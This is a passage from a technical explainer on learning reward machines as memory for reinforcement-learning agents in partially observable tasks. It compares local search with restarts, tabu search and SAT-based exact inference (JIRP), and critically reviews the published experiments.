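| Eating in the blue room leads from $u_1$ to $u_0$ | 80 | 20 | 150.7 |

Each change lowers the score, and the result is a sensible machine in which $u_0$ means there is no cookie and $u_1$ means there is one somewhere. But the three-state machine from the earlier comparison scores 145.6 and the four-state machine 130.3, and the search cannot reach either from here by taking only steps that lower the score.

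To add a state $u_2$ for "the cookie must be in the green room", the search has to change three transitions. Finding the blue room empty must lead from $u_1$ to $u_2$, eating the cookie must lead from $u_2$ to $u_0$, and pressing the button again must lead from $u_2$ to $u_1$. If the search makes only the first change, the machine enters $u_2$ and stays there for the rest of the episode. It can then no longer track whether there is a cookie, so the score gets worse. If the search makes only the second or third change, the score stays the same because the machine never enters $u_2$. No other single change improves the score, so the two-state machine is a local optimum.

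### Two ways to continue

At this point, local search with restarts draws a new random machine. Tabu search instead moves to the best neighbor, even if it scores worse, and keeps a list of machines it has already visited so that it doesn't go straight back. The pseudocode below simplifies the two algorithms from Toro Icarte and colleagues, with arrows marking the lines that differ.

```
LOCAL SEARCH WITH RESTARTS

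best ← none
until the step limit is reached:
    M ← random machine with at most u_max states
    score M; if M beats best, best ← M
    until the step limit is reached:
        score every neighbor of M                        ◄
        if none scores lower than M, restart             ◄
        M ← the neighbor with the lowest score           
        if M beats best, best ← M
return best
```

```
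TABU SEARCH

best ← none
tabu ← empty list with room for 100 machines             ◄
until the step limit is reached:
    M ← random machine with at most u_max states
    score M; if M beats best, best ← M
    until the step limit is reached:
        add M to tabu (if full, drop the oldest)         ◄
        score every neighbor of M that is not on tabu    ◄
        if there is no such neighbor, restart            ◄
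        M ← the one with the lowest score
        if M beats best, best ← M
return best
```

The table illustrates the difference with an invented landscape of eight machines. Each machine's neighbors are the ones next to it, and lower scores are better.

| Machine | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Starting from A, local search moves to B and then to C. The neighbors of C score 6 and 5, so the search stops there and restarts. A restart from A, B, C or D ends at C again, while one from E, F, G or H ends at G, the global optimum. Each start therefore has an even chance of finding G, and three starts find it with probability 7/8.

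Tabu search also moves from A to B and then C. B is now on the tabu list, so the search moves to D even though D scores worse than C. It cannot return from D to C, so it climbs to E and then descends to F and G. It then moves to H, where it has no permitted neighbor left, and restarts. It has already saved G as the best machine so far.

The tabu list has to be long enough to keep the search from cycling. If it held only the current machine, the search would move from C to D, return to C because C scores better than E, and repeat these moves forever. A list of two machines is enough to prevent this on a line, but in a larger space the machines around a local optimum can form longer loops. If four good machines form a ring and every way out scores worse, the search can circle indefinitely unless the list holds all four.

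### What belongs on the list

Glover (1989), in *Tabu Search*, presents the method as a way to guide any procedure that moves from one solution to the next. Ordinary hill climbing stops at the first local optimum. Tabu search always makes the best permitted move, even if it isn't an improvement, and uses a short-term memory to avoid undoing recent moves. Glover contrasts this with simulated annealing, which descends slowly to improve its chances of reaching a better local optimum. Tabu search can descend quickly because a local optimum doesn't stop it.

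Glover's lists usually record features of recent moves, not whole solutions. In one of his examples, the search divides weighted items into sets so that each set's total weight is close to a target. When it moves an item out of a set, it records the set and the item's weight, and for a while it may not move any item of that weight into that set. The equivalent for reward machines would be to record which transition the search has just changed and forbid changing it back.

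Toro Icarte and colleagues put complete machines on the tabu list instead. This prevents any cycle no longer than the list, but Glover, Taillard and de Werra, in *A user's guide to tabu search*, consider this form normally only of theoretical interest, because whole solutions can take up a lot of memory and because it is a limited way of using the search's history. Memory hardly matters for reward machines, since 100 tables with 200 entries each contain only 20,000 numbers.

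The second objection matters more, because many tables behave identically. In the two-state cookie machine, the traces use only 14 of the 90 transitions. The other 76 belong to states that the machine never enters, or to labels that cannot occur in $u_0$, such as a room with a cookie in view. Each could be redirected to nine other states, so, ignoring the self-loop constraint, 684 of the 810 neighbors have the same score as the current machine. Tabu search will choose any of these before it accepts a worse one. It can spend a long time changing transitions that have no effect, and the tabu list doesn't prevent this because each variant counts as a new machine. Two unused transitions in a ten-state machine can be set in 100 ways, which is as many machines as the list holds.

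These moves can still lead to the three-state machine. If they happen to give $u_2$ the right two outgoing transitions, redirecting a transition into $u_2$ improves the score, and the search can reach that machine. But the score doesn't guide the search to those two transitions, because all the intermediate machines score the same. A list of recently changed transitions would at least stop the search from trying every value of the same unused entry.

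Lists of features can forbid good solutions that the search has never visited. Glover therefore adds aspiration criteria, which are conditions for ignoring the list. A common one, which Glover and colleagues use in an example about placing workshops in a factory, allows a forbidden move if it leads to the best solution so far. A list of whole machines doesn't need this exception, because the search has already scored every machine on it.

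Glover and colleagues also say that a good tabu search needs longer-term memory, both to intensify the search around features that good solutions share and to diversify it by steering it towards different kinds of solutions. The version for reward machines has no such memory. Its restarts diversify the search, but at random and without regard to where it has already been.

### Do they eventually find an optimum?

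Toro Icarte and colleagues claim that both methods eventually find an optimal machine. In local search, the score falls at every step and there are only finitely many machines, so every descent ends and a restart follows. Each restart draws a machine uniformly at random, so the probability of never drawing an optimal one approaches zero as the number of restarts grows.

For tabu search, the argument works only if the search either finds an optimum or restarts. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume in a footnote that the tabu list is large enough. If the list can hold every machine the search visits, the search never visits one twice and must eventually run out of permitted neighbors. If the list is too short, the search can enter a cycle longer than the list and never restart.

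A restart also requires all neighbors of the current machine to be on the tabu list at once, which cannot happen with 1,800 neighbors and a list of 100. In the cookie task, a ten-state machine has up to 810 neighbors and a five-state machine up to 180, so tabu search with the published settings probably never restarted. It would then have been one long walk from a random machine, which may partly explain why local search with restarts found better machines in the 2021 comparison.

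When every move is forbidden, Glover's procedure instead lifts the oldest restrictions first until a move becomes available. He notes that in simple settings this leads to an optimum in a finite number of steps if the tabu list can keep growing, but that no application had yet needed a growing list. Later work made the theory more precise. *On the convergence of tabu search* (2001) takes up his rule for cases where the search has to revisit old solutions, and *Tabu search and finite convergence* (Glover and Hanafi, 2002) studies when the method finishes in finitely many steps.

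We can infer little from this about a search that has to finish in minutes. Suppose that an optimal machine has ten states and 20 labels, and that the traces never use half of its 200 transitions. The unused transitions can take any value, which gives $10^{100}$ equivalent tables. Renaming the nine states other than $u_0$ multiplies this by 362,880. A random table would still have only about a $4 \times 10^{-95}$ chance of being optimal, and at a billion draws per second the first success would take around $10^{78}$ years. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the space is too large to expect optimal solutions from their implementations.

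In practice, the result depends on how many starting machines lead downhill to a good one, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also provides no way to recognize an optimum, so the program returns the best machine it has seen when its time runs out.

### The cost of scoring the neighbors

A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues was mainly concerned about whether the search would scale, and asked how long it took and how often the agent had to repeat it. In the published paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues report that a simple Python program with 62 parallel workers took less than 2.5 minutes on a training set of one million steps in each of their tasks. They identify scoring the neighbors as the main bottleneck.

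A million steps of the cookie task compress to about 49,000 labels. A ten-state machine has 810 neighbors, so scoring them all by running each over the whole set means processing about 39 million labels at every step of the search. Without compression, the figure would be 810 million.

The neighbors are easy to score in parallel because each score is independent of the others. With 62 workers, each scores about 13 of the 810 neighbors, and the program then picks the lowest score. The steps must run in sequence because each step's neighbors depend on the machine chosen in the previous step. Local search with restarts could also run several descents in parallel, but a single tabu walk cannot be split this way.

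More workers don't help for long if the number of labels grows. Each additional property can double the number of labels, although many combinations may never occur. If ten properties occurred in every combination, there would be 1,024 labels, and a ten-state machine would have 92,160 neighbors.

Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from large neighborhood search. These methods free part of a solution and search for a better way to fill it in while the rest stays fixed. In the cookie task, a program could free all transitions into and out of one spare state. The three changes that add $u_2$ would then form a single move, so the search would not have to pass through worse machines or find the right transitions by luck. There would be far too many combinations to score them all, so a second heuristic or an exact solver would have to choose among them.

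The search can also score only some of the neighbors, which Glover and colleagues recommend when scanning all of them takes too long. In the extreme case, it scores one random neighbor per step. Simulated annealing does this, always accepting an improvement and accepting a worse solution with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. The random searches that Mahmud and Hutter proposed for learning an agent's memory are also of this kind. Each step takes very little computation, but the search no longer compares the neighbors to find the best change.

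### Earlier searches for automata

Researchers applied similar heuristics to automata long before reward machines, mostly in grammatical inference, which aims to learn a grammar or automaton from example strings. In 1982, Tomita published a method for building finite automata by hill climbing. *Regular grammatical inference from positive and negative samples by genetic search* (Dupont, 1994) used an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones, to learn from strings that the automaton should accept and strings that it should reject. *Grammatical inference using Tabu Search* (Giordano, 1996) brought tabu search to the field 23 years before its use for reward machines.

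In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried optimizing the predictive objective with evolutionary algorithms, mixed integer programming, and Benders decomposition, which splits a large optimization problem into a main problem and smaller subproblems. They chose local search because it found the best reward machines when time was short.

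## Learning the machine and the policy together

The search works on a fixed set of traces, which a new agent has to record itself. Its first traces may leave out much of what can happen in the task, so Toro Icarte and colleagues run the search during the agent's training. The agent learns a policy for its current machine and looks for another when it detects an event that the current machine rules out.

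### The training loop

The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps, which is 40 episodes of the cookie task. A search over the resulting traces produces the first machine and its sets $N(u,\sigma)$ of possible next labels. The agent then begins ordinary reinforcement learning over pairs of observation and machine state.

```
traces ← 200,000 steps of random actions
machine, sets ← search(traces)
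policy ← untrained
start an episode with the machine in u0
repeat:
    choose an action from policy(observation, machine state)
    receive the next observation and reward; compute the label
    look up the next machine state
    update the policy with this step
    if the label is not in sets[old machine state, old label]:
        add the current episode to traces
        search again on the enlarged traces
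        if the new machine scores lower than the current one:
            switch to the new machine
            policy ← untrained
            end the episode
        recompute sets
```

Suppose the agent pressed the button only four times during the warm-up, and the cookie happened to appear in the green room each time. A machine with one state for "no cookie" and one for "cookie in the green room" would predict these traces perfectly. When the agent later sees a cookie in the blue room, that label is not in the set the machine predicted, so the program adds the episode to the traces and searches again. A machine that distinguishes the two rooms can now score better, and the agent switches to it.

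In other cases the machine is fine but the data were incomplete. For example, it may be that no agent in the warm-up found the cookie in the blue room, walked away from it and looked into the green room. The first time this happens, even the perfect four-state machine fails the check. The new search finds nothing better, so the agent keeps its machine and its policy. The recomputed set contains the new label, so the same event will not trigger another search. A detector error can trigger a search in the same way.

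In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the machines that tabu search found during training with perfect machines they had built by hand, scoring both on the same traces. Most of the learned machines scored at least as well as the perfect ones. When a learned machine scores better, it suggests that the traces are incomplete, as in the example of the four cookies in the green room. They expected the agent to fill such gaps as training continued.

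However, the check can miss a machine with too little memory. The one-state cookie machine puts everything that can follow "hallway" into a single set. Once the agent has seen each kind of room, no label can fall outside that set, so the agent could keep this useless machine until training ends. In general, a machine that distinguishes fewer situations has larger sets and fails the check less often. The check therefore finds gaps in the data. The quality of each search is important because the loop may never search again if the first search ends at a poor machine despite good data.

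When the agent adopts a new machine, it discards its whole policy and has to learn a new one from scratch. The old policy depends on what each machine state meant, and $u_2$ may mean something else in the new machine. Yet much of what the agent has learned, such as how to walk from one room to another, would still be useful. Toro Icarte and colleagues list reusing this knowledge as an open problem, and point out that Xu and colleagues, working with fully observable tasks, carry some of the learned values over to a new machine.

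### Sharing experience between machine states

Toro Icarte and colleagues train the policy in two ways. The first uses double DQN, or DDQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The network takes the observation and the machine state as input, and a step from $(o,u)$ to $(o',u')$ with reward $r$ moves its estimate for action $a$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q'\big(o', u', \arg\max_{a'} Q(o',u',a')\big)$$

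$Q$ is the current network and $Q'$ an older copy, which the program refreshes every 100 steps to keep the targets stable.

The second way is Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018 for fully observable tasks with handmade machines. It learns a separate value function $Q_u$ for each machine state. After a single step $(o,a,o')$ with label $\sigma' = L(o,a,o')$, it works out what would have happened in every machine state $u$, and moves each $Q_u(o,a)$ towards

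$$\delta_r(u,\sigma') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(o',a'), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma')$$

With ten machine states, one step in the environment can provide ten updates. If the agent learns to cross the hallway while it looks for the button, it also learns to cross it while it looks for a cookie. QRM converges to an optimal policy when the agent sees the full environment state and stores its values in a table. DQRM is the version of QRM that uses one neural network per machine state.

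Under partial observability, sharing introduces a bias. The observation $o'$ that followed $o$ and $a$ may depend on something hidden, and the machine state can carry information about it. Suppose an agent with the four-state cookie machine has entered the green room 100 times. It entered 60 times in $u_0$ or $u_3$, when the room had to be empty, 20 times in $u_2$, when the cookie had to be there, and 20 times in $u_1$, when it found a cookie half the time. It therefore saw a cookie 30 times. If every value function learns from all 100 entries, each one reflects a 30% chance of a cookie, regardless of what its machine state indicates about where the cookie is.

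Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the bias with the predicted sets. They use a step to update $Q_u$ only if the label after the step is in $N(u,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the label before it. An empty green room is impossible in $u_2$, so the 70 entries into an empty room are not used to update $Q_{u_2}$. The 30 entries into a room with a cookie are not used to update $Q_{u_0}$ or $Q_{u_3}$.

| Machine state | True chance of a cookie in the green room | Learned from all entries | Learned with the filter |
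|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no cookie | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| $u_1$: green or blue | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| $u_2$: green | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| $u_3$: blue | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The filter has no effect on $u_1$, because both outcomes are possible there. The remaining bias does little harm in the cookie task, where an agent that has pressed the button should look into one of the rooms whatever the exact probabilities are. It would matter in a task where the best action depends on those probabilities. Removing the bias completely would require the probability of each step in each machine state, but the sets record only whether the step is possible.

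Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example in which the filter fails completely. A hidden force pulls the agent down, so moving up usually takes it down instead, and a button switches the force on or off. A two-state machine can track the force perfectly. But the only properties are "pressed the button" and "ate the cookie", and both are possible whether the force is on or off. Steps the agent took while the force was on therefore also update the value function for when it is off. DDQN avoids this bias because it updates its estimates only for the machine state in which the step took place.

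### Three tasks on one floor plan

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks. The first is the cookie task, and the other two use the same rooms, hallway and limited view. In all three, the agent's actions fail 5% of the time.

In the symbol task, the orange room shows one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow pointing left or right. All three symbols also appear in both the green and the blue room. The agent has to go to the matching symbol, and if there is an arrow, it has to do so in the room the arrow indicates. The episode ends at the first symbol the agent reaches, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. There are nine possible instructions, since each symbol can come with a left arrow, a right arrow or none. A machine that remembers the full instruction needs a state for each, plus one for an agent that has not read it yet, which adds up to the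 limit of ten states.

In the two-keys task, the agent has to reach a coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs a different key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. Both keys may be in the green room, both in the blue room, or one in each, so the agent has to remember where it has looked and what it found. It passes through the hallway at least four times. The perfect machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues built by hand for this task has seven states.

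The experiments compared the learned machines with four other agents. One was DDQN without a machine, which received the last ten observations instead. The others were A3C, ACER and PPO, published in 2016 and 2017, each of which used an LSTM to summarize the history. All agents received the same map of the visible room and the current output of the labelling function.

| | Learned machines with DDQN or DQRM | DDQN with ten observations | A3C, ACER and PPO with LSTMs |
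|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A machine with at most ten states | The last ten observations | A vector that the network learns to update |
| Runs per task | 30 | 5 | At least 30 for each method |
| Settings | The same in every run | The same as with a machine | Network size and learning rate drawn at random for each run |
| Curve shown | Median, with the middle half of the runs | Best run in each period | Best run in each period |

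### What the agents learned

The four comparison agents did better than an agent acting at random but made little progress on any task. The agents with learned machines did far better. In the 2019 experiments, which used tabu search, they came close to an optimal policy in the cookie and symbol tasks. In 2021, Toro Icarte and colleagues reported an optimal policy in the cookie task and a nearly optimal one in the symbol task. They did not claim an optimal or nearly optimal policy in the two-keys task, where DQRM reached considerably better policies than DDQN with a learned machine.

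Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the agents using local search with restarts and then using tabu search, changing only the search method. Restarts improved the results considerably over those of 2019. DQRM learned faster than DDQN with a machine, but with tabu search it was also less stable. They suggest two reasons. Tabu search probably found worse machines, as it did when they compared the search methods on fixed traces. DQRM also relies more heavily on the machine, using its transitions and rewards to generate additional experience, so an error in the machine affects more of its updates. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by giving both algorithms the same flawed machine.

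Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the DDQN and DQRM agents the same perfect machine in a small experiment on the two-keys task, described in the supplement to their 2019 paper. Both agents took 50,000 random steps before they began to learn. Over the next 100,000 steps, the DDQN agent spent much of its time at the second door without a key. Its single network had learned that the coffee room leads to a reward, and applied this even when the agent could not get in. The DQRM agent spent less time at that door without a key. It has a separate network for the last stage, when it is carrying a key and only one door is still closed.

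After a million steps, both agents could solve the task, DQRM in 83 steps and DDQN in 102. When the DDQN agent found one room empty, it went in and out many times before trying the other. The DQRM agent went straight to the other room, though it then went in and out of that one a few times before taking a key. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their main experiments, a reward of 1 received 83 steps later is worth only about 0.00016. They believe that sharing experience helps the agent learn faster how early steps lead to such a distant reward. But the experiment used a single random seed, and DQRM differs from DDQN both in sharing experience and in having separate networks, so the results cannot show how much either contributes.

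### Was the comparison fair?

Showing the best run for the comparison agents and the median for the learned machines favors the comparison agents. Their curves can combine several runs, since a different run may be the best in each period of 10,000 steps. A fairer comparison would therefore have widened the learned machines' lead. A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues still asked why they did not evaluate every method the same way. Doing so would have shown how much the comparison agents varied.

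Giving every agent the labels was also sensible. Otherwise, the agents with reward machines could have outperformed the LSTMs simply because the labelling function indicated when they had pressed a button. Since the LSTMs received the same labels, the difference in performance must come from how the agents used them.

There is more reason to doubt that the comparison agents were as good as they could have been. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that ten observations are enough in principle, because the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps. But an agent that spends ten steps in the hallway has only observations of the hallway, and no longer knows which room it came from. A walk of nine steps has a 37% chance of including at least one failed action, and a DDQN agent that is still exploring loses further steps. The reviewer expected a longer history to solve the tasks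 and asked whether Toro Icarte and colleagues had tried one. Another reviewer called the choice of comparison methods biased and asked for one that learns a model of the POMDP, since a reward machine is itself a kind of model.

The LSTM agents may also have needed more careful tuning. *The act of remembering* (2020) used PPO with an LSTM as a baseline on two other grid tasks that require memory. The baseline needed a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ on one task and $10^{-5}$ on the other, and choosing these values improved its performance considerably. Toro Icarte and colleagues drew learning rates at random from the range between these two values. Some of their 30 runs should have come near a good learning rate, but few would have combined it with a good network size. Their results show that the agents failed with the settings and training time they were given, which is not enough to support their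 conclusion that the tasks are unsolvable by A3C, ACER and PPO.

The three tasks are also very similar. They share one floor plan, and all are difficult because the hallway looks the same whatever has happened before. A finite machine suits such problems well because the agent only needs to remember a few discrete facts, such as which room holds the cookie. The results don't show how well the method would work when the hidden information is a quantity, such as the speed of another vehicle, or when there are hundreds of relevant facts.

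### Later agents

These experiments compare learned machines with recurrent agents from 2016 and 2017, so they don't show how the machines would do against newer agents. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which can use individual earlier observations instead of compressing them into one vector. In one of its tasks, an agent must first find colored beacons whose colors and positions change at random, which resembles reading the instruction in the symbol task. But its experiments don't include the three-room tasks, so they can't show whether a transformer would beat a learned machine there.

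Later work on automata rarely allows a direct comparison either. Rens and Raskin made the actions in their version of the cookie task deterministic and added a separate action for eating, so their agent faced an easier problem. Wu and colleagues left the local search method out of their comparison, arguing that its runtime and quality depend only on its tuning. That is a weak reason, because they could have given it a fixed time limit and reported the result.

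Wu and colleagues did test their automata with a learning agent. They used recorded traces to infer a two-state reward machine and a seven-state transition machine that predicts the next observation. An ordinary Q-learning agent that used both as memory then converged to an optimal policy in a randomly generated 25-by-25 grid. They did not need to search again during training because the initial traces were rich enough. But the method requires a deterministic environment, so it could not handle the random cookie or the 5% of actions that fail.

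### Where the detectors come from

Giving the labels to the other agents made the comparison fairer, but all the agents still depended on a labelling function that someone wrote for the task. In the two-keys task, its properties include "exactly one key in this room", "exactly two keys in this room" and "carrying a key". Whoever chose them already knew that the agent would have to count keys. A reviewer of the 2019 paper said that preparing such a function did not look trivial, and Toro Icarte and colleagues agree that defining good detectors may be an obstacle in practice.

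The labels that the detectors must provide depend on the machine's purpose. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires labels that preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. In the cookie task, the single property "the agent just ate a cookie" would meet this requirement. But if the machine also serves as memory for an agent that cannot see everything, the labels must include the events that reveal hidden facts, and these events are hard to list without knowing the task well.

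One solution is to do without a separate labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) attach formulas to the machine's transitions and evaluate them directly on the observation. A formula might test whether a coordinate exceeds a threshold. One of their two algorithms also learns the machine. They report the same results as with existing reward machine methods, without a user having to write a labelling function for each environment. They aim to handle rewards that depend on the past, so their results don't show whether formulas learned this way would also capture hidden changes in the environment.

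Other groups use pretrained models. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) points out that a machine's symbols mean nothing until they are connected to the environment, and it learns this connection from limited data. However, its labelling function takes the full state of the environment as input, which an agent in a POMDP doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a task description in ordinary language and uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to decide which properties hold in each image. One of its three test domains is a partially observable 3D world in which the agent collects objects. The vision-language model removes most of the manual work, but it sometimes mislabels an image, which can send the machine into the wrong state.

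Pretrained foundation models can also generate the machine itself, as in *ARM-FM* (2025). A task description may be enough for this if it includes everything the agent has to remember. "Press the button, then eat the cookie" gives the order of events but omits the rule that if the green room is empty, the cookie is in the blue one. The predictive search can find that rule in the traces.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers reward machines from data with the help of automata suggested by a language model. Its algorithm looks for the smallest machine that agrees with the recorded rewards. Whenever the environment returns rewards that contradict the current machine, the algorithm adds the new trace to its data and infers another machine. Each new machine differs from all the earlier ones, and only finitely many machines are no larger than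 the true one. The algorithm therefore reaches a machine equivalent to the true one, provided that the language model's suggestions are eventually compatible with it. The loop by Toro Icarte and colleagues has no such guarantee, because each of its searches may miss the best machine. But the 2024 algorithm's guarantee covers only the rewards, so it does not ensure that the machine is useful as memory.

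## Exact inference with SAT and other solvers

Xu and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind in 2019 for an algorithm they call JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies). If the solver always returns the smallest machine that fits the data, the agent eventually has a correct machine and learns an optimal policy with it. This result is the strongest case for exact inference, but it covers only tasks in which the agent sees the full state of its environment and only the reward depends on the past.

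Their main example is a car that has to drive from A to B. On a priority road it must not stop at intersections, and on an ordinary road it must stop at each one for exactly one time step. After about 100 steps, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the car has reached B without breaking a rule. The agent always sees where the car is, which is enough to predict where it can go next. But the car's position does not show whether it broke a rule earlier, so predicting the reward requires memory. In the cookie task, by contrast, the label is enough to determine the reward, but the agent needs memory to predict what it will see.

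### The counterexample loop

JIRP alternates between learning a policy and correcting the machine:

```
machine ← initial guess
sample ← empty
repeat for every episode:
    run QRM with the machine; record the labels and rewards
    if the machine outputs other rewards for these labels:
        add the episode to sample
        machine ← smallest machine that fits sample
        reset the value functions
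```

The sample contains only counterexamples, meaning episodes whose rewards contradicted the machine at the time. This keeps the sample small, which matters because the solver has to process all of it.

Xu and colleagues call the preference for the smallest machine an Occam's razor strategy, and their proof depends on it. The true machine, which generates the rewards, fits every sample, so the smallest machine that fits never has more states than the true one. The counterexamples must therefore eventually end, as they do in the 2024 algorithm that uses a language model's suggestions.

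If larger machines were acceptable, a learner could fit every sample by giving each sequence of labels its own state. Such a machine would not generalize, and the agent might have to go through nearly every possible episode before it stopped finding counterexamples.

### How long the episodes must be

The end of the counterexamples does not yet show that the machine is right, because it might differ from the true one only on sequences longer than an episode. The theorem therefore requires

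$$\text{episode length} \;\ge\; 2^{|M|+1}\,(|A|+1) - 1$$

where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of states in the true machine. If this holds, JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows.

To derive the bound, Xu and colleagues turn each machine into an automaton that accepts only correct pairings of labels and rewards, which takes one extra state for errors. They also build an automaton that accepts the label sequences the environment can produce. Because different environment states can produce the same label, this automaton tracks sets of states, of which there are up to $2^{|M|}$. Running it alongside either machine's automaton gives at most $2^{|M|}(|A|+1)$ combined states. By a standard theorem, two automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states that differ must differ on some sequence of at most $n_1+n_2-1$ symbols. Adding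 the two sizes gives the bound.

It gives a required episode length of about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ steps for a three-state machine in one of Xu and colleagues' test environments, an office with 9 by 12 squares and therefore 108 environment states. Episodes in the experiments lasted 1,000 steps.

A more direct argument gives a much smaller bound. Suppose the environment, the true machine and the learned machine run side by side. There are at most $|M| \cdot |A|^2$ combinations of their three states. If a path leads to a step where the two machines output different rewards, cutting every loop out of the path still leaves a path to that step. So any reachable disagreement can be reached within $|M| \cdot |A|^2$ steps, which is 972 in the office example and fits into an episode. The length condition is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than the theorem suggests. Shehab and colleagues (2026)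 use the same argument for a related problem.

### Turning the question into a formula

JIRP needs a solver that finds the smallest machine that fits a given sample. Xu and colleagues propose generating a logical formula $\varphi_k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ that is satisfiable exactly when a machine with $k$ states fits the sample. Any assignment of truth values that satisfies it must also describe such a machine. They refer to earlier work on inferring ordinary automata for the method.

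One way to write such a formula uses three groups of variables:

- $d_{p,\sigma,q}$ is true if label $\sigma$ takes the machine from state $p$ to state $q$.
- $e_{p,\sigma,r}$ is true if the machine outputs reward $r$ when it reads $\sigma$ in state $p$.
- $x_{w,q}$ is true if the machine is in state $q$ after reading $w$, where $w$ is the beginning of a trace.

The formula then combines these constraints:

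1. For each state $p$ and label $\sigma$, exactly one $d_{p,\sigma,q}$ and exactly one $e_{p,\sigma,r}$ are true.
2. After each beginning $w$ the machine is in exactly one state, and before the first label that state is $u_0$.
3. If the machine is in $p$ after $w$, and $\sigma$ leads from $p$ to $q$, then it is in $q$ after $w$ followed by $\sigma$: $x_{w,p} \wedge d_{p,\sigma,q} \Rightarrow x_{w\sigma,q}$.
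4. If a trace continues $w$ with label $\sigma$ and reward $r$, the machine must output that reward: $x_{w,p} \Rightarrow e_{p,\sigma,r}$.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it brings coffee to the office, and the sample contains two traces.

| Trace | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | 0 |
| 2 | coffee, office | 0, 1 |

With $k = 1$, the machine is in $u_0$ before every label. By constraint 4, trace 1 requires it to output 0 for "office" in $u_0$, and trace 2 requires it to output 1 for the same pair. Constraint 1 allows only one reward, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no one-state machine fits.

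With $k = 2$, trace 1 again requires a reward of 0 for "office" in $u_0$. If "coffee" left the machine in $u_0$, the contradiction would return, so "coffee" must lead to $u_1$, where "office" earns 1. No constraint is now violated, and the solver can return a machine:

| | Reads "coffee" | Reads "office" |
|---|---|---|
| **In $u_0$** | goes to $u_1$, outputs 0 | next state open, outputs 0 |
| **In $u_1$** | next state and reward open | next state open, outputs 1 |

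The two traces leave four entries open, with two possible values each, so 16 machines are equally small and the solver may return any of them. It might return one that stays in $u_1$ after "office" and so predicts a second reward if the agent leaves and comes back without coffee. When the agent tries this and receives no reward, JIRP adds the trace "coffee, office, office" with rewards 0, 1, 0. "Office" must then lead from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, which leaves 8 machines. Proving that a machine is minimal therefore doesn't determine the entries that are still open, and JIRP needs further counterexamples to fix them.

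Raising $k$ one step at a time guarantees that the first satisfiable formula gives a smallest machine. Xu and colleagues note that a binary search over $k$ works too.

### Why JIRP's experiments used a heuristic

These formulas grow with the data. 1,000 episodes of 100 labels each have about 100,000 different beginnings if they overlap little. A machine with ten states then needs about a million variables of the form $x_{w,q}$, and constraint 3 alone adds around ten million clauses.

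Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues derive this directly from a 1978 result by Gold on regular languages. One can check a proposed machine quickly by running it over the traces, but all known algorithms for finding one take exponential time in the worst case. Modern SAT solvers often avoid the worst case, but the approach still does not scale to large problems.

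Their experiments therefore use a polynomial-time heuristic, RPNI-RM, which merges the states of a tree of traces, much like Wu and colleagues' method. When no more states can be merged, it sends all missing transitions to an additional sink state. On the two coffee traces, it would merge three of the tree's four states and keep the state after "coffee" separate. No trace shows what happens when the agent gets coffee twice in a row, so the heuristic would send that transition to a sink state and return three states instead of two.

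Xu and colleagues also made two changes that preserve the guarantee. The program collects counterexamples and infers a new machine only every 30 or 100 episodes, and it copies value functions from the old machine to matching states of the new one. But their experiments used RPNI-RM, which removes the guarantee, so they did not test the version of JIRP that the theorem covers.

That version reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps for the car, 150,000 in the office and 400,000 in a world based on Minecraft. For the car, both comparison methods stayed near zero for up to two million steps. One of them was Q-learning with a list of the labels that had occurred so far. Every label is soon on that list, so it can't record whether the car stopped correctly at each intersection. In a typical run with the car, the learned machine differed from the true one but output the same rewards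 for every label sequence that could occur.

### What changes when the state is hidden

The last step of JIRP's proof pairs each environment state with a machine state and shows that the reward is Markov over these pairs. The environment's transitions are already Markov, so ordinary Q-learning converges. The assumption of Markov transitions fails if the agent sees only observations.

In the cookie task, JIRP could settle on the one-state machine after the first cookie, because no later episode would contradict it. The one-state machine is a correct reward machine, which is all the proof guarantees.

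The rule for copying value functions depends on the same assumption. Xu and colleagues treat two machine states as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards for every sequence of labels, and they prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values. In the four-state cookie machine, the reward depends only on the label, so all four states are equivalent, even though the agent should go to the button in one of them and to the green room in another.

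### Exact solvers for the predictive objective

Exact solvers can minimize the predictive score instead of looking for the smallest machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote two models that let standard solvers do this for a given set of traces and a maximum number of states. Both models assign a machine state to each node of the prefix tree.

The first is a mixed integer linear program, in which the objective and all constraints must be linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Two groups of its variables match the SAT encoding: $d_{u,\sigma,u'}$ is 1 if $\sigma$ leads from $u$ to $u'$, and $x_{n,u}$ is 1 if the machine is in $u$ at node $n$. The constraint

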